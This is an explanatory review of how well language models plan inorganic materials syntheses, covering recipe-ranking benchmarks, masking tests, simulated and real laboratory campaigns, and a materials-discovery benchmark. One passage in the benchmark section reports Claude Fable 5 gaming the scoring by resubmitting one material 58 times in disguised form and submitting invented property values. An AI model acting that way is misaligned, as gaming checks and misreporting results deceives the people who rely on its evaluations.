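Suppose a model compares each pair of recipes A, B and C twice, with the order swapped the second time. It picks A over B both times and B over C both times, but its choice between A and C changes with the order, so each wins once. A has then won three of its four comparisons, B two and C one. The fitted strengths that best predict these totals are 0.76 for A, 0 for B and −0.76 for C. They give A a 68% chance of beating B and an 82% chance of beating C, which over two comparisons with each adds up to A's three wins. A and C tied when compared directly, but the fit still puts A well ahead because A beat B and B beat C.

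A small penalty on large strengths stops a recipe that wins every comparison from receiving an infinite strength. Altrove's test compared every pair of recipes equally often, so the ranking is the same as counting wins. The method is more useful to a laboratory that can compare only some of the pairs.

The team then compared each ranking with the measured purities using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.83 for M8 but −0.34 for M2, where GPT-5.6 Sol tended to rank the worse recipes higher.

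### Hiding the temperature or the chemistry

GPT-5.6 Sol could have reached 0.72 by understanding the compounds or by applying a general rule that considers only how the recipes use heat. Such a rule works for most of the targets. When the two recipes had different peak temperatures, the model chose the hotter one 72% of the time.

To separate the two explanations, the team repeated the same comparisons with parts of the prompt removed:

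| Hidden from GPT-5.6 Sol | Accuracy | Chose the hotter recipe | Answer changed with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 | 72% | 9% |
| Precursors | 0.72 | 71% | 9% |
| Target formula | 0.66 | 68% | 12% |
| Target formula and precursors | 0.68 | 88% | 6% |
| Atmosphere | 0.68 | 70% | 11% |
| Temperatures | 0.56 | 55% | 11% |
| All processing details | 0.49 | 48% | 46% |

Hiding the temperatures also removed the thermal budget, which combines temperature and time over the whole firing. The last row is a check on the method, with all processing details hidden. The two recipes then looked the same, and the model did no better than chance.

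Hiding all the chemistry lowered the accuracy by only 0.04, while hiding the temperatures lowered it by 0.16. This table shows where those losses occurred, target by target. The temperature trend is the rank correlation between peak temperature and purity, which is positive if hotter recipes tended to give a purer product.

| Target | Published reports | Temperature trend | Full prompt | No chemistry | No temperatures |
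|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | None | −0.55 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| M2 | None | +0.15 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| M3 | None | +0.46 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| M4 | Unclear | +0.76 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| M5 | 1–3 | +0.61 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| M6 | 1–3 | +0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| M7 | Many | +0.49 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| M8 | Many | +0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was most accurate on the targets where purity rose most steadily with temperature. Across the eight targets, the rank correlation between its accuracy and the steadiness of that rise was 0.91.

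The paper gives conflicting accuracy figures for the six thermally driven targets, M3 to M8. Its abstract gives 0.68 with the chemistry hidden and 0.56 with the temperatures hidden, but those are the averages for all eight targets. Hiding the chemistry lowered accuracy from 0.76 to 0.74 according to the results section, and from 0.74 to 0.72 according to the conclusion. The values for the individual targets average 0.76 and 0.74, so the results section appears to be right. Averaged the same way, accuracy on these six targets fell to 0.59 when the temperatures were hidden.

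Masking the chemistry and masking the temperatures are not quite equivalent tests. Both recipes in a pair have the same target and precursors, so the chemistry cannot favour either one by itself and can only help a judge interpret the difference in temperature. Hiding the temperatures removes the main difference between the recipes, and a human expert would struggle without them too. The 0.56 is therefore weak evidence of how much chemistry GPT-5.6 Sol knows. The small loss on M3 to M8 is better evidence that the model relied on a general preference for higher temperatures, although that preference was usually correct there and left little for chemical knowledge to improve.

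### M1, where hotter is worse

M1 is the only target whose purity fell as the temperature rose. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right recipe for it 62% of the time with the full prompt and 25% of the time without the formula and precursors. It mostly chose the hotter recipe when it lacked that information, but often chose the cooler one when it had it.

The model could not have remembered a published recipe for M1, because none exists. It may have recognized an element that evaporates easily, as bismuth and lead oxide do, or a family of compounds that decompose when hot. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Altrove has not named the elements. Either way, this is the best sign in the study that a model can apply chemical knowledge to an unfamiliar compound.

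This result still comes from only one target, and the effect was weaker in a smaller model. GPT-5.6 Luna matched Sol overall, at 0.73, but scored 0.48 on M1 with the full prompt and 0.25 without the chemistry. Giving Luna the formula improved its choices from poor to mediocre.

The furnace gas had a similar effect on M3. When the team withheld this information, Sol's accuracy on M3 fell from 0.71 to 0.42, while its accuracy on the other thermally driven targets hardly changed. Chemical information could also mislead the model. When the team withheld it, accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.57 on M2 and rose slightly even on M7, a compound with a large literature.

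### Known and new targets

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.78 on the four known targets and 0.62 on the three new ones. A gap this large could easily matter in a laboratory, but it could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.11).

With only seven targets, the test had almost no chance of giving a clearer result. The team calculated the p-value from how often a random division of the targets into groups of four and three would produce a gap at least as large. There are only 35 such divisions, so even a perfect separation, with every known target ahead of every new one, gives a p-value of 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

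The known and new targets also differ in more than novelty. The temperature trend averages +0.68 for the known targets and +0.02 for the new ones, so a judge that simply favored higher temperatures would do better on the known group. Two of the three new targets, M1 and M2, never became very pure and have no large differences in purity, which are easier to judge on most targets.

Contamination seems unlikely to be the main cause. If the model had memorized published recipes for the known targets, hiding the formulas and precursors should have removed its advantage on them. Instead, the gap widened, with scores of 0.75 and 0.53.

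M3 and M7 have almost the same temperature trend, at +0.46 and +0.49, but nobody has published a synthesis of M3, while M7 is a standard battery material. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.71 on M3 and 0.66 on M7, which suggests that its score depends more on whether higher temperatures improve a target's synthesis than on whether anyone has made the target before. One pair of compounds cannot settle the question, though, and eight targets are enough to show a bias toward high temperatures but not to measure how much novelty lowers scores.

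### Answers that change with the order

GPT-5.6 Sol judged each pair of recipes twice, once in each order, and changed its answer in 11% of comparisons for the new targets and 5% for the known ones. The rate was 1% for M8, one of the targets it judged most accurately, and 14% for M1. Across the eight targets, accuracy tended to be lower where it changed its answer more often (rank correlation of −0.79).

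A chemist can easily run the same check by asking a question again with the options swapped. A changed answer is a good reason for doubt, but a stable one is weak evidence that the model is right. When the team hid the target and precursors, reversals fell to 6% because the model was following a simpler rule, even though it was now wrong on three-quarters of the M1 pairs.

Changing the prompt can also make a model's answers look more reliable without making them more accurate. Using the cheaper Luna model, the team tried 14 prompts, some with extra information and some with advice on comparing recipes. Accuracy stayed between 0.71 and 0.73, but the share of hotter recipes chosen ranged from 65% to 95%. The 95% came from a detailed checklist that prioritized temperature, which also reduced reversals from 11% to 6% but slightly lowered accuracy. The team chose the shortest prompt for its main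 results based on the benchmark itself. This can inflate a score, but accuracy varied so little between prompts that the effect must be small.

### A simulated search for the best recipe

Biased judgments may still reduce the number of experiments needed. To test this, the team replayed its results as a search. In each round, a method picks three recipes and is then given their purities, and the search continues until no recipes are left.

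Laboratories often use Bayesian optimization for such searches. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the results of completed experiments to predict the result of each untried one and estimate the uncertainty of that prediction. The program then chooses the most promising experiments. Altrove's version considered five features, including the peak temperature, the total holding time and the presence of air. The model has no results to learn from in the first round, so a fixed rule chose three varied recipes. The team also tested a thermal heuristic that tries the hottest recipes first and breaks ties in favour of longer firing.

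Before any data existed, GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking of the recipes had a correlation of 0.47 with the true order, compared with −0.13 for the Gaussian process's opening rule and 0.04 for a random order. The Gaussian process caught up by round two, and by round three it had found more of the top three recipes than GPT-5.6 Sol had. By round five, both had found 80% of them.

The team summarized each search with two measures. Ranking efficiency is 1 if a method tries the recipes from best to worst, 0.5 if the order is arbitrary and 0 if it tries them from worst to best. The early-success score gives most weight to finding good recipes at the very start. A recipe counts as good if its purity is at least three-quarters of the best measured for that target.

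| Method | Ranking efficiency | Efficiency on M1 | Efficiency on M2 | Early success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, shown earlier results | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Gaussian process | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Thermal heuristic | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Random order | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

Trying the hottest recipe first did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol over the whole search and found good recipes sooner. On M1, however, this heuristic did far worse than a random order, while the model did better than random. A chemist with a new target does not know whether it will behave like M8 or like M1, so the model offers some protection against the heuristic's worst failure. This protection is limited, because on M2 the model did worse than a random order and the heuristic did better.

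The Gaussian process looks weak in the table partly because the table averages scores across all eight targets. On M1, where it had no initial bias toward high temperatures to correct, its early-success score was 0.78, compared with 0.33 for GPT-5.6 Sol and almost zero for the heuristic.

In one version of the search, the team added the three best and two worst results so far to the model's prompt. This raised ranking efficiency from 0.74 to 0.78 but made almost no difference on M1. After seeing hot recipes fail repeatedly, a chemist would probably try cooler ones first, but the model did not.

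### Other tests of models as planners

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, found that older models responded even less to experimental results. They had models choose genes to switch off and molecules to test, and in some runs they secretly shuffled the results between candidates. A model that learned from its experiments should have done worse with shuffled results. In the gene tests, the models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found about as many successful candidates either way. The small gain in Altrove's search may mean that newer models use feedback better, but confirming this would require repeating the search with shuffled results.

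The broader evidence on materials agrees that language models start well but usually lose to a fitted statistical model. Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization*, tested five models whose weights anyone can download. Each model started with one known result and chose materials one at a time from a list until it found the best. The table gives the average number of choices this took when the model saw the whole list:

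| Property to maximize | Materials in the list | Random choice | Gaussian process | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerr rotation (a magnetic effect on light) | 921 | 462 | 8 | 23–111 |
| Magnetic coercivity | 921 | 448 | 92 | 195–290 |
| Strength of steels | 312 | 159 | 43 | 44–88 |
| Electrostrain of barium titanate ceramics | 81 | 40 | 18 | 14–28 |

These tasks concern compositions rather than firing conditions, and the measurements come from published datasets that the models may have been trained on. Still, every model beat random choice on every task, and three of the five beat the Gaussian process on the ceramics.

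The length of the list also caused problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose mostly from the beginning of the steel list and hardly ever from beyond the hundredth entry. When Demir and colleagues split the lists into groups of 20 and had the winners compete, DeepSeek's average on Kerr rotation fell from 111 choices to 17. But the same method made Qwen3.5-27B slightly worse than random choice on coercivity. Altrove's pairwise comparisons avoid long lists, but they need far more questions.

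A language model's usefulness also depends on the type of decision. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (2025) compared language models with Bayesian optimization on six sets of chemical reactions. It recommends language models for choosing between many distinct options, such as different reagents, when a laboratory can run only a few experiments. It recommends Bayesian optimization for continuous settings and unfamiliar chemistry. Altrove kept the precursors the same and varied mostly temperatures and times, so its test may have left out the decisions for which language models are most useful.

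A laboratory can also combine the methods by letting a language model choose the first experiments and a statistical model choose the rest. *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026) tested this against a standard method that spreads the first experiments evenly over the possible settings. Starting with the language model's suggestions gave better results for the same number of samples. This fits Altrove's finding that a language model's advice is most useful before the first measurements.

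### Questions about mechanism

A model can prefer the hotter recipe without knowing why heat helps. An early attempt to test knowledge of mechanisms came from Pu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging large language models for nano synthesis mechanism explanation*. They wrote 775 multiple-choice questions about how gold nanoparticles grow, based on more than 220 papers. One question concerned how the speed at which gold forms from solution affects the shape of the particles. (Faster growth is less balanced and can produce unusual crystal faces.)

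Claude 3 Opus answered 84.8% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 80.5%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The freely downloadable models scored between 44.7% (Gemma) and 70.4% (Mixtral).

A model might choose the right letter by luck, so for five of the downloadable models the researchers also calculated a confidence score, the average probability a model assigns to the correct letter. A model that assigns 55% to the correct answer and divides the rest among the other three gets a full point under ordinary marking but a confidence score of 0.55. Mixtral's confidence score was about 8% higher than its accuracy, and Vicuna-33B's was about 6% lower.

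Pu and colleagues concluded that the models understood the mechanisms and were not just guessing. The scores do rule out guessing, but they don't show whether the models understood the mechanisms or remembered them, because a model can be just as confident about a sentence it has seen before. GPT-4 also helped extract the findings and turn them into questions, which may have given it an advantage on the test.

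Answer options helped considerably in a harder follow-up test. Pu, Lin and Chen (2025), in *Mechanisms of Matter*, tested 14 models on eight kinds of nanomaterial, first with multiple-choice questions and then with fill-in-the-blank questions on the same knowledge. The best score was 62% with options and 35% without them. The marking software accepted an answer only if its wording was similar enough to the expected term, so it may have rejected some correct answers. The test left out the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, so its scores are a poor guide to what the best current models know.

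### Synthesis in a simulator

A simulator can test a complete plan without a known correct recipe to compare it with, since any plan that reaches the goal counts as correct. Staley, Arbaugh and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling Language Models with Physics-based Simulation for Synthesis of Inorganic Materials*, built such a simulator for niobium and oxygen, which form several oxides. The steps in a plan could be adding niobium or oxygen, changing the temperature, or waiting.

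The simulator looks up which phases are stable at the chosen composition and temperature, and then moves the mixture towards them:

change in a phase's share = (stable share − starting share) × (1 − e^−kt)

Here t is the waiting time in seconds and k is the reaction rate, which rises steeply with temperature. With the published settings, a reaction is about 65% complete after an hour at 900 kelvin and almost finished after two minutes at 1,500 kelvin. At room temperature (300 kelvin), practically nothing happens. A successful plan for a room-temperature product therefore has to include heating the mixture, waiting and cooling it again.

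The researchers gave GPT-4o four problems and let it try plans in the simulator before answering. They ran each problem ten times and compared the results with those of A*, a standard search algorithm that uses no knowledge of chemistry.

| Start | Goal | GPT-4o | A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niobium | NbO at 300 K | 20% | Solved |
| Niobium | Half NbO, half liquid at 2,200 K | 0% | Not solved |
| Niobium | Half NbO₂, half Nb₂O₅ at 300 K | 0% | Not solved |
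| Nb₂O₅ | NbO at 300 K | 40% | Solved |

GPT-4o solved fewer problems reliably than A* but searched far fewer states. It examined about ten per run, while A* examined roughly 100,000 for the first problem and ten million for the last. A* ran out of memory on the other two problems. GPT-4o evidently had enough knowledge of heating and cooling to start with sensible plans.

GPT-4o's failures mostly involved quantities or forgotten conditions. Its best plan for the half-liquid mixture produced the right phases but in the wrong proportions, 61% NbO and 39% liquid. For the mixture of NbO₂ and Nb₂O₅, its best plan with the original prompt used 65% oxygen atoms. NbO₂ contains 67% and Nb₂O₅ contains 71%, so heating that composition could not have produced only those two oxides. After Staley and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, GPT-4o solved this problem in some runs.

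When GPT-4o had to turn Nb₂O₅ into NbO, it first tried only heating the Nb₂O₅, although NbO contains a larger share of niobium. It added niobium only after several attempts had failed in the simulator. In one run it then made almost pure NbO but did not cool it from 2,100 kelvin to the required 300.

Nobody appears to have published results for a newer model on these four problems. The simulator is also much simpler than a furnace, so a plan that works in the simulator could still fail in the lab. The simulator has no grains or contacts between them, so a competing phase cannot form first, as SrMoO₄ does in the synthesis of Sr₂FeMoO₆.

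### More than 500 candidates and one plausible route

Altrove's model only had to choose between recipes that a chemist had designed. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven models had to invent a new material and explain how to make it. Discovered Materials is a San Francisco startup that builds AI agents for finding chip materials, and it raised $9 million in August 2026, according to Evertiq's *US startup Discovered Materials closes $9 million seed round* (2026). It therefore has a commercial interest in the problem it is measuring, and it published the results on its own website.

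The models searched for electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which could help cool stacked chips. A successful candidate had to meet calculated limits for heat conduction, electrical behaviour and stiffness. It also had to be dynamically stable, meaning that its atoms return to their places after a small disturbance. A dynamically stable crystal can still lie well above the convex hull.

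All seven models found candidates that met the limits. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged four per run, Claude Opus 5 averaged 3.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in last place, averaged 1.3. Together they produced more than 500 previously unknown materials, but only one of these had a synthesis route that the company considered plausible. The company published the verdicts on the recipes of four models:

| Model | Critically flawed | Could try, but unlikely to work | Plausible |
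|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The most common fault was that a recipe gave no reasonable way to form the intended phase. These materials are thin films, so a recipe has to specify a deposition method, precursors, equipment and conditions that would make the atoms form one particular structure. Some recipes would have been dangerous to try.

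The verdicts are predictions, since a language model graded the recipes using criteria written by thin-film specialists. The company says these specialists reviewed and calibrated the grading. A strict grader could reject routes that would work. One test would be to give it successful recipes from real laboratories without saying where they came from. The low success rate may also be due as much to the candidates as to the recipes. If many of the proposed crystals are impossible to make, no chemist could write a good recipe for them.

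The number of candidates may also be misleading, because the models sometimes cheated. In an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger repeating units, which the duplicate-detection software did not recognize. In another, it made 15 submissions in a row with an invented value for heat conduction, although the instructions asked for values calculated with its tools. The company recalculates those values itself, so the invented numbers should not have affected the scores.

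Discovered Materials is now trying to make the one candidate with a plausible route. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since these tests, and those models may write better recipes.

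## Carrying out a model's synthesis plan in the laboratory

Laboratories have begun to carry out synthesis plans that language models wrote or helped write. The plans' success rates depend heavily on who chose the target materials and what counted as a successful synthesis.

### A chemist and a model plan the same syntheses

The most direct comparison of human and model plans is *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery*, from Johns Hopkins University in July 2026. Gregory Bassen, a chemist there, wrote a plan for each of 21 compounds, and a language model wrote another in reply to a short request for a procedure. The team carried out every plan in two parallel trials, following only the written text, and identified the products by X-ray diffraction. The paper's main text does not name the model that wrote the plans. GPT-5.2 appears only in a later comparison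 of furnace temperatures, so the results are weak evidence about any particular generation of models.

The researchers chose all the targets from one family of layered oxides, the Ruddlesden–Popper series:

Aₙ₊₁BₙO₃ₙ₊₁

A and B are metals, and n is the number of layers of perovskite, a common oxide structure, between one separating layer and the next. With strontium and titanium, n = 1 gives Sr₂TiO₄ and n = 2 gives Sr₃Ti₂O₇. SrTiO₃ has no separating layers. Chemists had already reported 12 of the 21 compounds.

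For those 12, a trial succeeded if diffraction detected the target, even as a minor part of the product. For the other nine, it succeeded if the diffraction pattern showed evidence of any new phase, intended or not. The trial counts for the unreported compounds come from the paper's percentages and its description of individual results.

| Target | Chemist, round one | Model, round one | Round two |
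|---|---|---|---|
| BaCeO₃, La₂NiO₄, La₃Ni₂O₇, SmCoO₃, Sr₂IrO₄, SrTiO₃, Sr₂TiO₄, Sr₃Ti₂O₇, Sr₄Ti₃O₁₀ | Made | Made | Not needed |
| LaNiO₃ | Made | Not made | Not repeated |
| La₄Ni₃O₁₀ | Not made | Not made | Both made it |
| Sm₂CoO₄ | Not made | Not made | Neither made it |
| Ba₂TbO₄ (unreported) | New phase in both trials | New phase in both trials | See below |
| Ba₂CeO₄ (unreported) | New phase in one trial | New phase in both trials | See below |
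| Ba₃Ce₂O₇, Ba₄Ce₃O₁₀, Ba₅Ce₄O₁₃, Sm₃Co₂O₇, Sm₄Co₃O₁₀, Sr₅Ti₄O₁₃, Sr₆Ti₅O₁₆ (unreported) | No new phase | No new phase | See below |

In round one, the chemist's plans produced 83% of the known compounds and the model's produced 75%. The difference comes entirely from LaNiO₃. The paper gives standard errors of 8 and 9 percentage points, which treat the two trials of each plan as independent. Counting each compound once raises the errors to about 11 and 12.5 points, so the study could not have detected even a fairly large difference between the two planners.

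The team did not test a default recipe, which would have been the most useful control. For example, they could have mixed the ordinary oxides and carbonates in the right proportions and fired every sample at 1,200 °C in air. If that had also made nine of the 12 known compounds, the team's result would show mainly that these compounds are easy to make.

### Two plans for BaCeO₃

The two plans for barium cerate (BaCeO₃) suggest that some of them are. Both start from barium carbonate and cerium dioxide, and both produced the pure compound under quite different conditions:

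| | Chemist | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere | Flowing oxygen | Air |
| First firing | 900 °C for 12 hours | 900–1,000 °C for 8–10 hours |
| Second firing | 1,000 °C for 12 hours, only if needed | 1,200–1,400 °C for 10–12 hours |
| Heating rate | 100 °C per hour | 3–5 °C per minute (180–300 °C per hour) |
| Mixing | "Thoroughly", no method given | Agate mortar or ball mill |
| Crucible | Not specified | Alumina, or platinum if available |

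The peak temperatures differ by at least 200 °C. The team attributes both successes to the ingredients' strong tendency to form BaCeO₃, which can be made under a wide range of conditions. For such a compound, a predicted firing temperature can be off by 100 °C without harming the synthesis.

The model's plan contains more detail, but it also leaves more choices to whoever carries it out, who has to pick a temperature from a 200-degree range and choose between two ways of grinding. One later plan included two separate routes to Ba₂CeO₄. The trials were meant to check whether a plan could be repeated, but the first used the solid-state route and gave a new phase, while the second used a molten-salt route and did not.

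The chemist's plans were not always repeatable either. Two trials of the same first-round plan for Ba₂CeO₄ gave different results. The team could not say why, but suggested differences between furnaces, humidity or the quality of the starting materials as possible causes.

### Nickel, oxygen and a molten salt

LaNiO₃ is harder to make because its nickel must be in the +3 state, which requires enough oxygen around it. High temperatures make that state harder to maintain because hot oxides tend to release oxygen. The model proposed an ordinary solid-state synthesis, which failed. Bassen used a flux, a molten salt in which the ingredients can dissolve and come into contact. Like the melt that speeds up YBCO formation, a flux carries atoms quickly, so it usually lets a chemist work at a lower temperature, where nickel keeps its oxygen more easily.

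The flux method was new, and Bassen and colleagues described it in a separate 2026 preprint that may not have been in the model's training data. The result therefore reflects a specialist's access to recent laboratory work as much as any difference in chemical reasoning. A model given that preprint in its prompt might have suggested the same method.

Both planners failed to make La₄Ni₃O₁₀ at first, because neither plan used a high enough temperature and oxygen pressure. Neither planner succeeded with Sm₂CoO₄ in either round. The only reported synthesis of that compound grew it under argon from a molten zone heated by laser diodes. The team thinks that atoms moved too slowly in the powders it used for the compound to form.

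### The second round

The team repeated a known target only if both the model and the chemist had failed to make it, which left La₄Ni₃O₁₀ and Sm₂CoO₄. The model and the chemist each used the first-round results to write a new plan, and the only success was with La₄Ni₃O₁₀.

The results probably helped, since they showed that the conditions had been too mild. But a second plan might have worked by chance. The team could have checked by asking the model for another plan without showing it the results, or after showing it results from a different compound, much as Gupta, Hartford and Liu shuffled their results.

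The paper reports success rates of 22% for the chemist and 14% for the model on the unreported compounds after feedback. These rates and their error bars match totals over both rounds, 8 of 36 trials for the chemist and 5 of 36 for the model. If so, the chemist succeeded in 5 of 18 trials in round two alone, and the model in 1 of 18. The chemist seems to have made better use of the feedback, but a gap that large would arise by chance nearly a fifth of the time, even if all the trials were independent.

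No recipe from either planner is known to have produced any of the nine unreported compounds as intended. The attempts at Ba₂TbO₄ and Ba₂CeO₄ gave products whose diffraction peaks the team could index to a unit cell, but the team did not solve their structures and left them as a challenge to other researchers. Some of the other targets may be impossible to make with any recipe. Members of the series with n above 3 tend to separate into simpler members, and the team considers Ba₅Ce₄O₁₃ much less likely to form than Ba₄Ce₃O₁₀.

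The study did produce one new compound with a solved structure, Ba₃PtO₅, by accident. The team had decided to try growing single crystals because of the unidentified peaks from Ba₂TbO₄. Bassen's second-round plan called for heating barium carbonate, potassium carbonate and terbium oxide in a platinum crucible, and the barium carbonate reacted with the crucible. Another new crystal appeared when someone cleaned the crucible with hydrochloric acid and left the acid to evaporate, a step not in the plan. The paper credits the collaboration with discovering Ba₃PtO₅ but describes no suggestion from the model that led to it.

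### Thin films of Rb₃BiI₆

A laboratory can also use a model to set up a search, then use measurements to guide the rest. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Toyota Research Institute did this in *Synthesizing like a chemist*. They made new films in every round, whereas Altrove's simulated campaign replayed finished experiments. They chose rubidium bismuth iodide (Rb₃BiI₆) as the target because they could find no report of anyone making it. They present it as a test case and do not expect it to make a good solar cell.

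The researchers searched Google Scholar with four queries and gave the papers they found to Qwen2.5-14B, a small model that runs on a laptop. The model extracted any information on Rb₃BiI₆, recipes for related compounds, information on other compounds of rubidium, bismuth and iodine, and general advice on fixing poor films. The researchers describe this as bringing human tacit knowledge into the loop, although papers contain little of it.

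Qwen then proposed a range for each of five settings: the spin speed of the glass, the concentration of the solution, the annealing temperature, the ratio of two solvents and the ratio of the two iodides. It suggested 12 sets of conditions within those ranges to try first, and the researchers made three films under each set.

A camera that records a spectrum at every pixel scored each film for coverage, uniformity and apparent phase purity, all within ten minutes. A Bayesian optimization program then fitted one Gaussian process to each score and picked the six sets of conditions most likely to improve on the best trade-offs found so far. After three such rounds, the researchers had tried 30 sets of conditions and made 90 films.

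The researchers ran a second campaign of the same size without the model. Its first 12 sets of conditions came from Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads points evenly over each setting's range. To compare the starting batches, they counted the films that no other film beat on one score without doing worse on another. Nine of the 36 films made from the model's suggestions qualified, compared with three of the 36 from Latin hypercube sampling. Each set of conditions produced three films, so those nine might come from only three recipes. The campaign that started with the model's suggestions stayed ahead and ended with the better film.

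The control campaign differed from the model's in two ways. The model chose both the ranges and the points within them, while the control sampled wide generic ranges, such as annealing anywhere from 100 to 300 °C. The researchers point out that sampling evenly within the model's ranges would have separated the two effects. If that had worked just as well, the model would have contributed by ruling out poor conditions, which is still useful. They also ran each campaign only once, so luck could account for some of the model's lead.

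A clean film of the wrong compound could also get a high purity score, and the search would then have steered towards that compound. The software looked for films in which nearly all pixels had the same band gap, the energy above which a semiconductor absorbs light. It excluded a window around 1.9 to 2.1 eV, where the likely impurity Rb₃Bi₂I₉ absorbs, but it did not require the value expected for Rb₃BiI₆.

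The X-ray diffraction pattern of an optimized film fits a cubic crystal with a repeating unit 12.64 ångströms wide, about what the researchers expected for Rb₃BiI₆. The pattern also has small peaks from Rb₃Bi₂I₉. Their method tests the size of the repeating unit but does not determine the positions of the atoms. They did not rule out Rb₇Bi₃I₁₆, another possible product, or measure the ratio of the elements, and they call the identification provisional.

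### Two-dimensional semiconductors at Duke

Published recipes often fail on another laboratory's equipment. Haozhe Wang's group at Duke University tried to address this by describing its own equipment in the problem it gave to a model. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., 2026) describes the work as part of a larger test of Co-Scientist, Google's system of cooperating AI agents.

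The group wanted single layers of molybdenum disulfide (MoS₂), molybdenum diselenide (MoSe₂) and tungsten disulfide (WS₂), semiconductors three atoms thick. It grows such materials by chemical vapor deposition, in which gases react on a hot surface. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, adapted the growth recipes to the laboratory's constraints within minutes. Schmidgall and colleagues report that all three materials grew on the first attempt.

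Wang explained the approach to the journalist Sun Tao (2026) in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* ("A materials scientist who dares to hand the laboratory to AI"). The group had found that many good published results depend on particular equipment, modifications and working habits. It therefore combined the published literature with the conditions available in its own laboratory, so that the model would choose among recipes the furnace could run. Wang describes these conditions only in general terms. To judge how much the model had to work out, another group would need specifics such as the tube size, the gas lines and how the temperature varies along the furnace.

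The claimed time saving is relative to the months of trial and error that Wang's students expected. Their expectation is a weak baseline, especially since the three materials are well studied and Wang spent a doctorate learning to grow two-dimensional materials on a large scale. A stronger test would have compared the first attempt using the model's plan with a student's first attempt using a published recipe adapted to the same furnace. If the student's attempt had also worked, the model would have saved hours of reading, not months of failed growths.

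Three successes in three attempts also leave the success rate uncertain. Even if the group tried no other materials, the result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 37%. Zhang Jiaheng, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore whom Sun Tao interviewed, wants to see the method progress from single successes to a steady success rate and work on other materials and equipment.

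A less familiar synthesis took many more attempts. The group wanted to grow a titanium carbide of the MXene family, a class of layered materials it had not made before. The usual route uses titanium tetrachloride, which is toxic and reacts violently with air. Co-Scientist suggested using hexachloroethane instead, a powder that is fairly stable in air, and generated more than 200 recipes. The researchers ran about 25 experiments before they saw the target's characteristic peak. The product is layered and resembles the intended carbide, but they have not yet confirmed its atomic structure.

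Wang stresses that people remained essential to the work, which was not a fully closed loop. Other groups have come closer to a closed loop. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026), an agent ran 18 thin-film experiments autonomously.

### Twenty-four predicted oxides

Researchers at Johns Hopkins, MIT and Duke chose which materials to make, whereas Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) left most of that choice to software in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*. The team, at Altrove and the Technical University of Munich, started with 4.4 million calculated crystal structures and scored each for synthesizability with two neural networks, one using only its composition and the other using its structure.

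The team kept only the highest-scoring candidates and removed those containing platinum-group metals, which left about 15,000. Keeping only non-toxic oxides left about 500. A language model with web search then judged whether anyone had already made each one. Experts removed compounds with common formulas or implausible oxidation states, which cut the list to 80. The team picked 24 with similar recipes so that it could fire them in two batches of 12.

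For the recipes, one specialized program ranked possible precursors and another, SyntMTE, the small network described earlier, predicted the temperatures. Because each batch shared a furnace, the published recipes use only two temperatures, 965 °C and 1,030 °C, always for eight hours. The experiment is therefore a better test of the choice of targets and precursors than of SyntMTE's predictions for individual compounds.

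Eight of the 24 samples stuck to their crucibles, and the team could not analyse them. Of the other 16, seven contained their targets, two contained a different crystal form of the same composition, and seven failed. The team reports a success rate of 7 of 16, or 44%, counting the stuck samples as unfinished. The confirmed rate across all 24 samples is 29%, and it would rise to 63% if all eight stuck samples contained their targets.

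A sample counted as a success if diffraction detected the target, but the amount of target varied widely. Nd₃BTeO₉ was nearly pure, with less than 5% of the diffraction intensity coming from an unknown phase. Nd₃Mn₂Sb₃O₁₄ made up 72% of its sample and DyAl₃(BO₃)₄ made up 62%, but the target form of Y₂MnFeO₆ made up only 3.3%. That form may well be present, because adding it to the fit explained several peaks that nothing else did, but a sample with so little of it would be of little use to a chemist.

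Six of the seven compounds had been reported before, and the exception was the 3.3% of Y₂MnFeO₆. The language model's web search had evidently missed much of this earlier work. The Materials Project, a large public database, labels a structure "theoretical" if it has no matching entry in the main catalogue of experimental crystal structures. The team relied on this label but found that it was wrong for several of its compounds. Others matched entries that the database already listed as made. Even Nd₃BTeO₉ had appeared in a 2023 paper, though without a structure file.

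Known compounds are of some use in judging the pipeline, because the software had treated several of them as unmade and still ranked them highly. The nearest thing to a control is a preliminary trial with the composition network alone, in which none of nine candidates formed, but most of those candidates were unrealistic forms of well-known compounds. The team did not run the two trials side by side. It also did not fire a matching set of oxides chosen by calculated stability, which would have tested whether the synthesizability score added anything.

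### How often predicted compounds form

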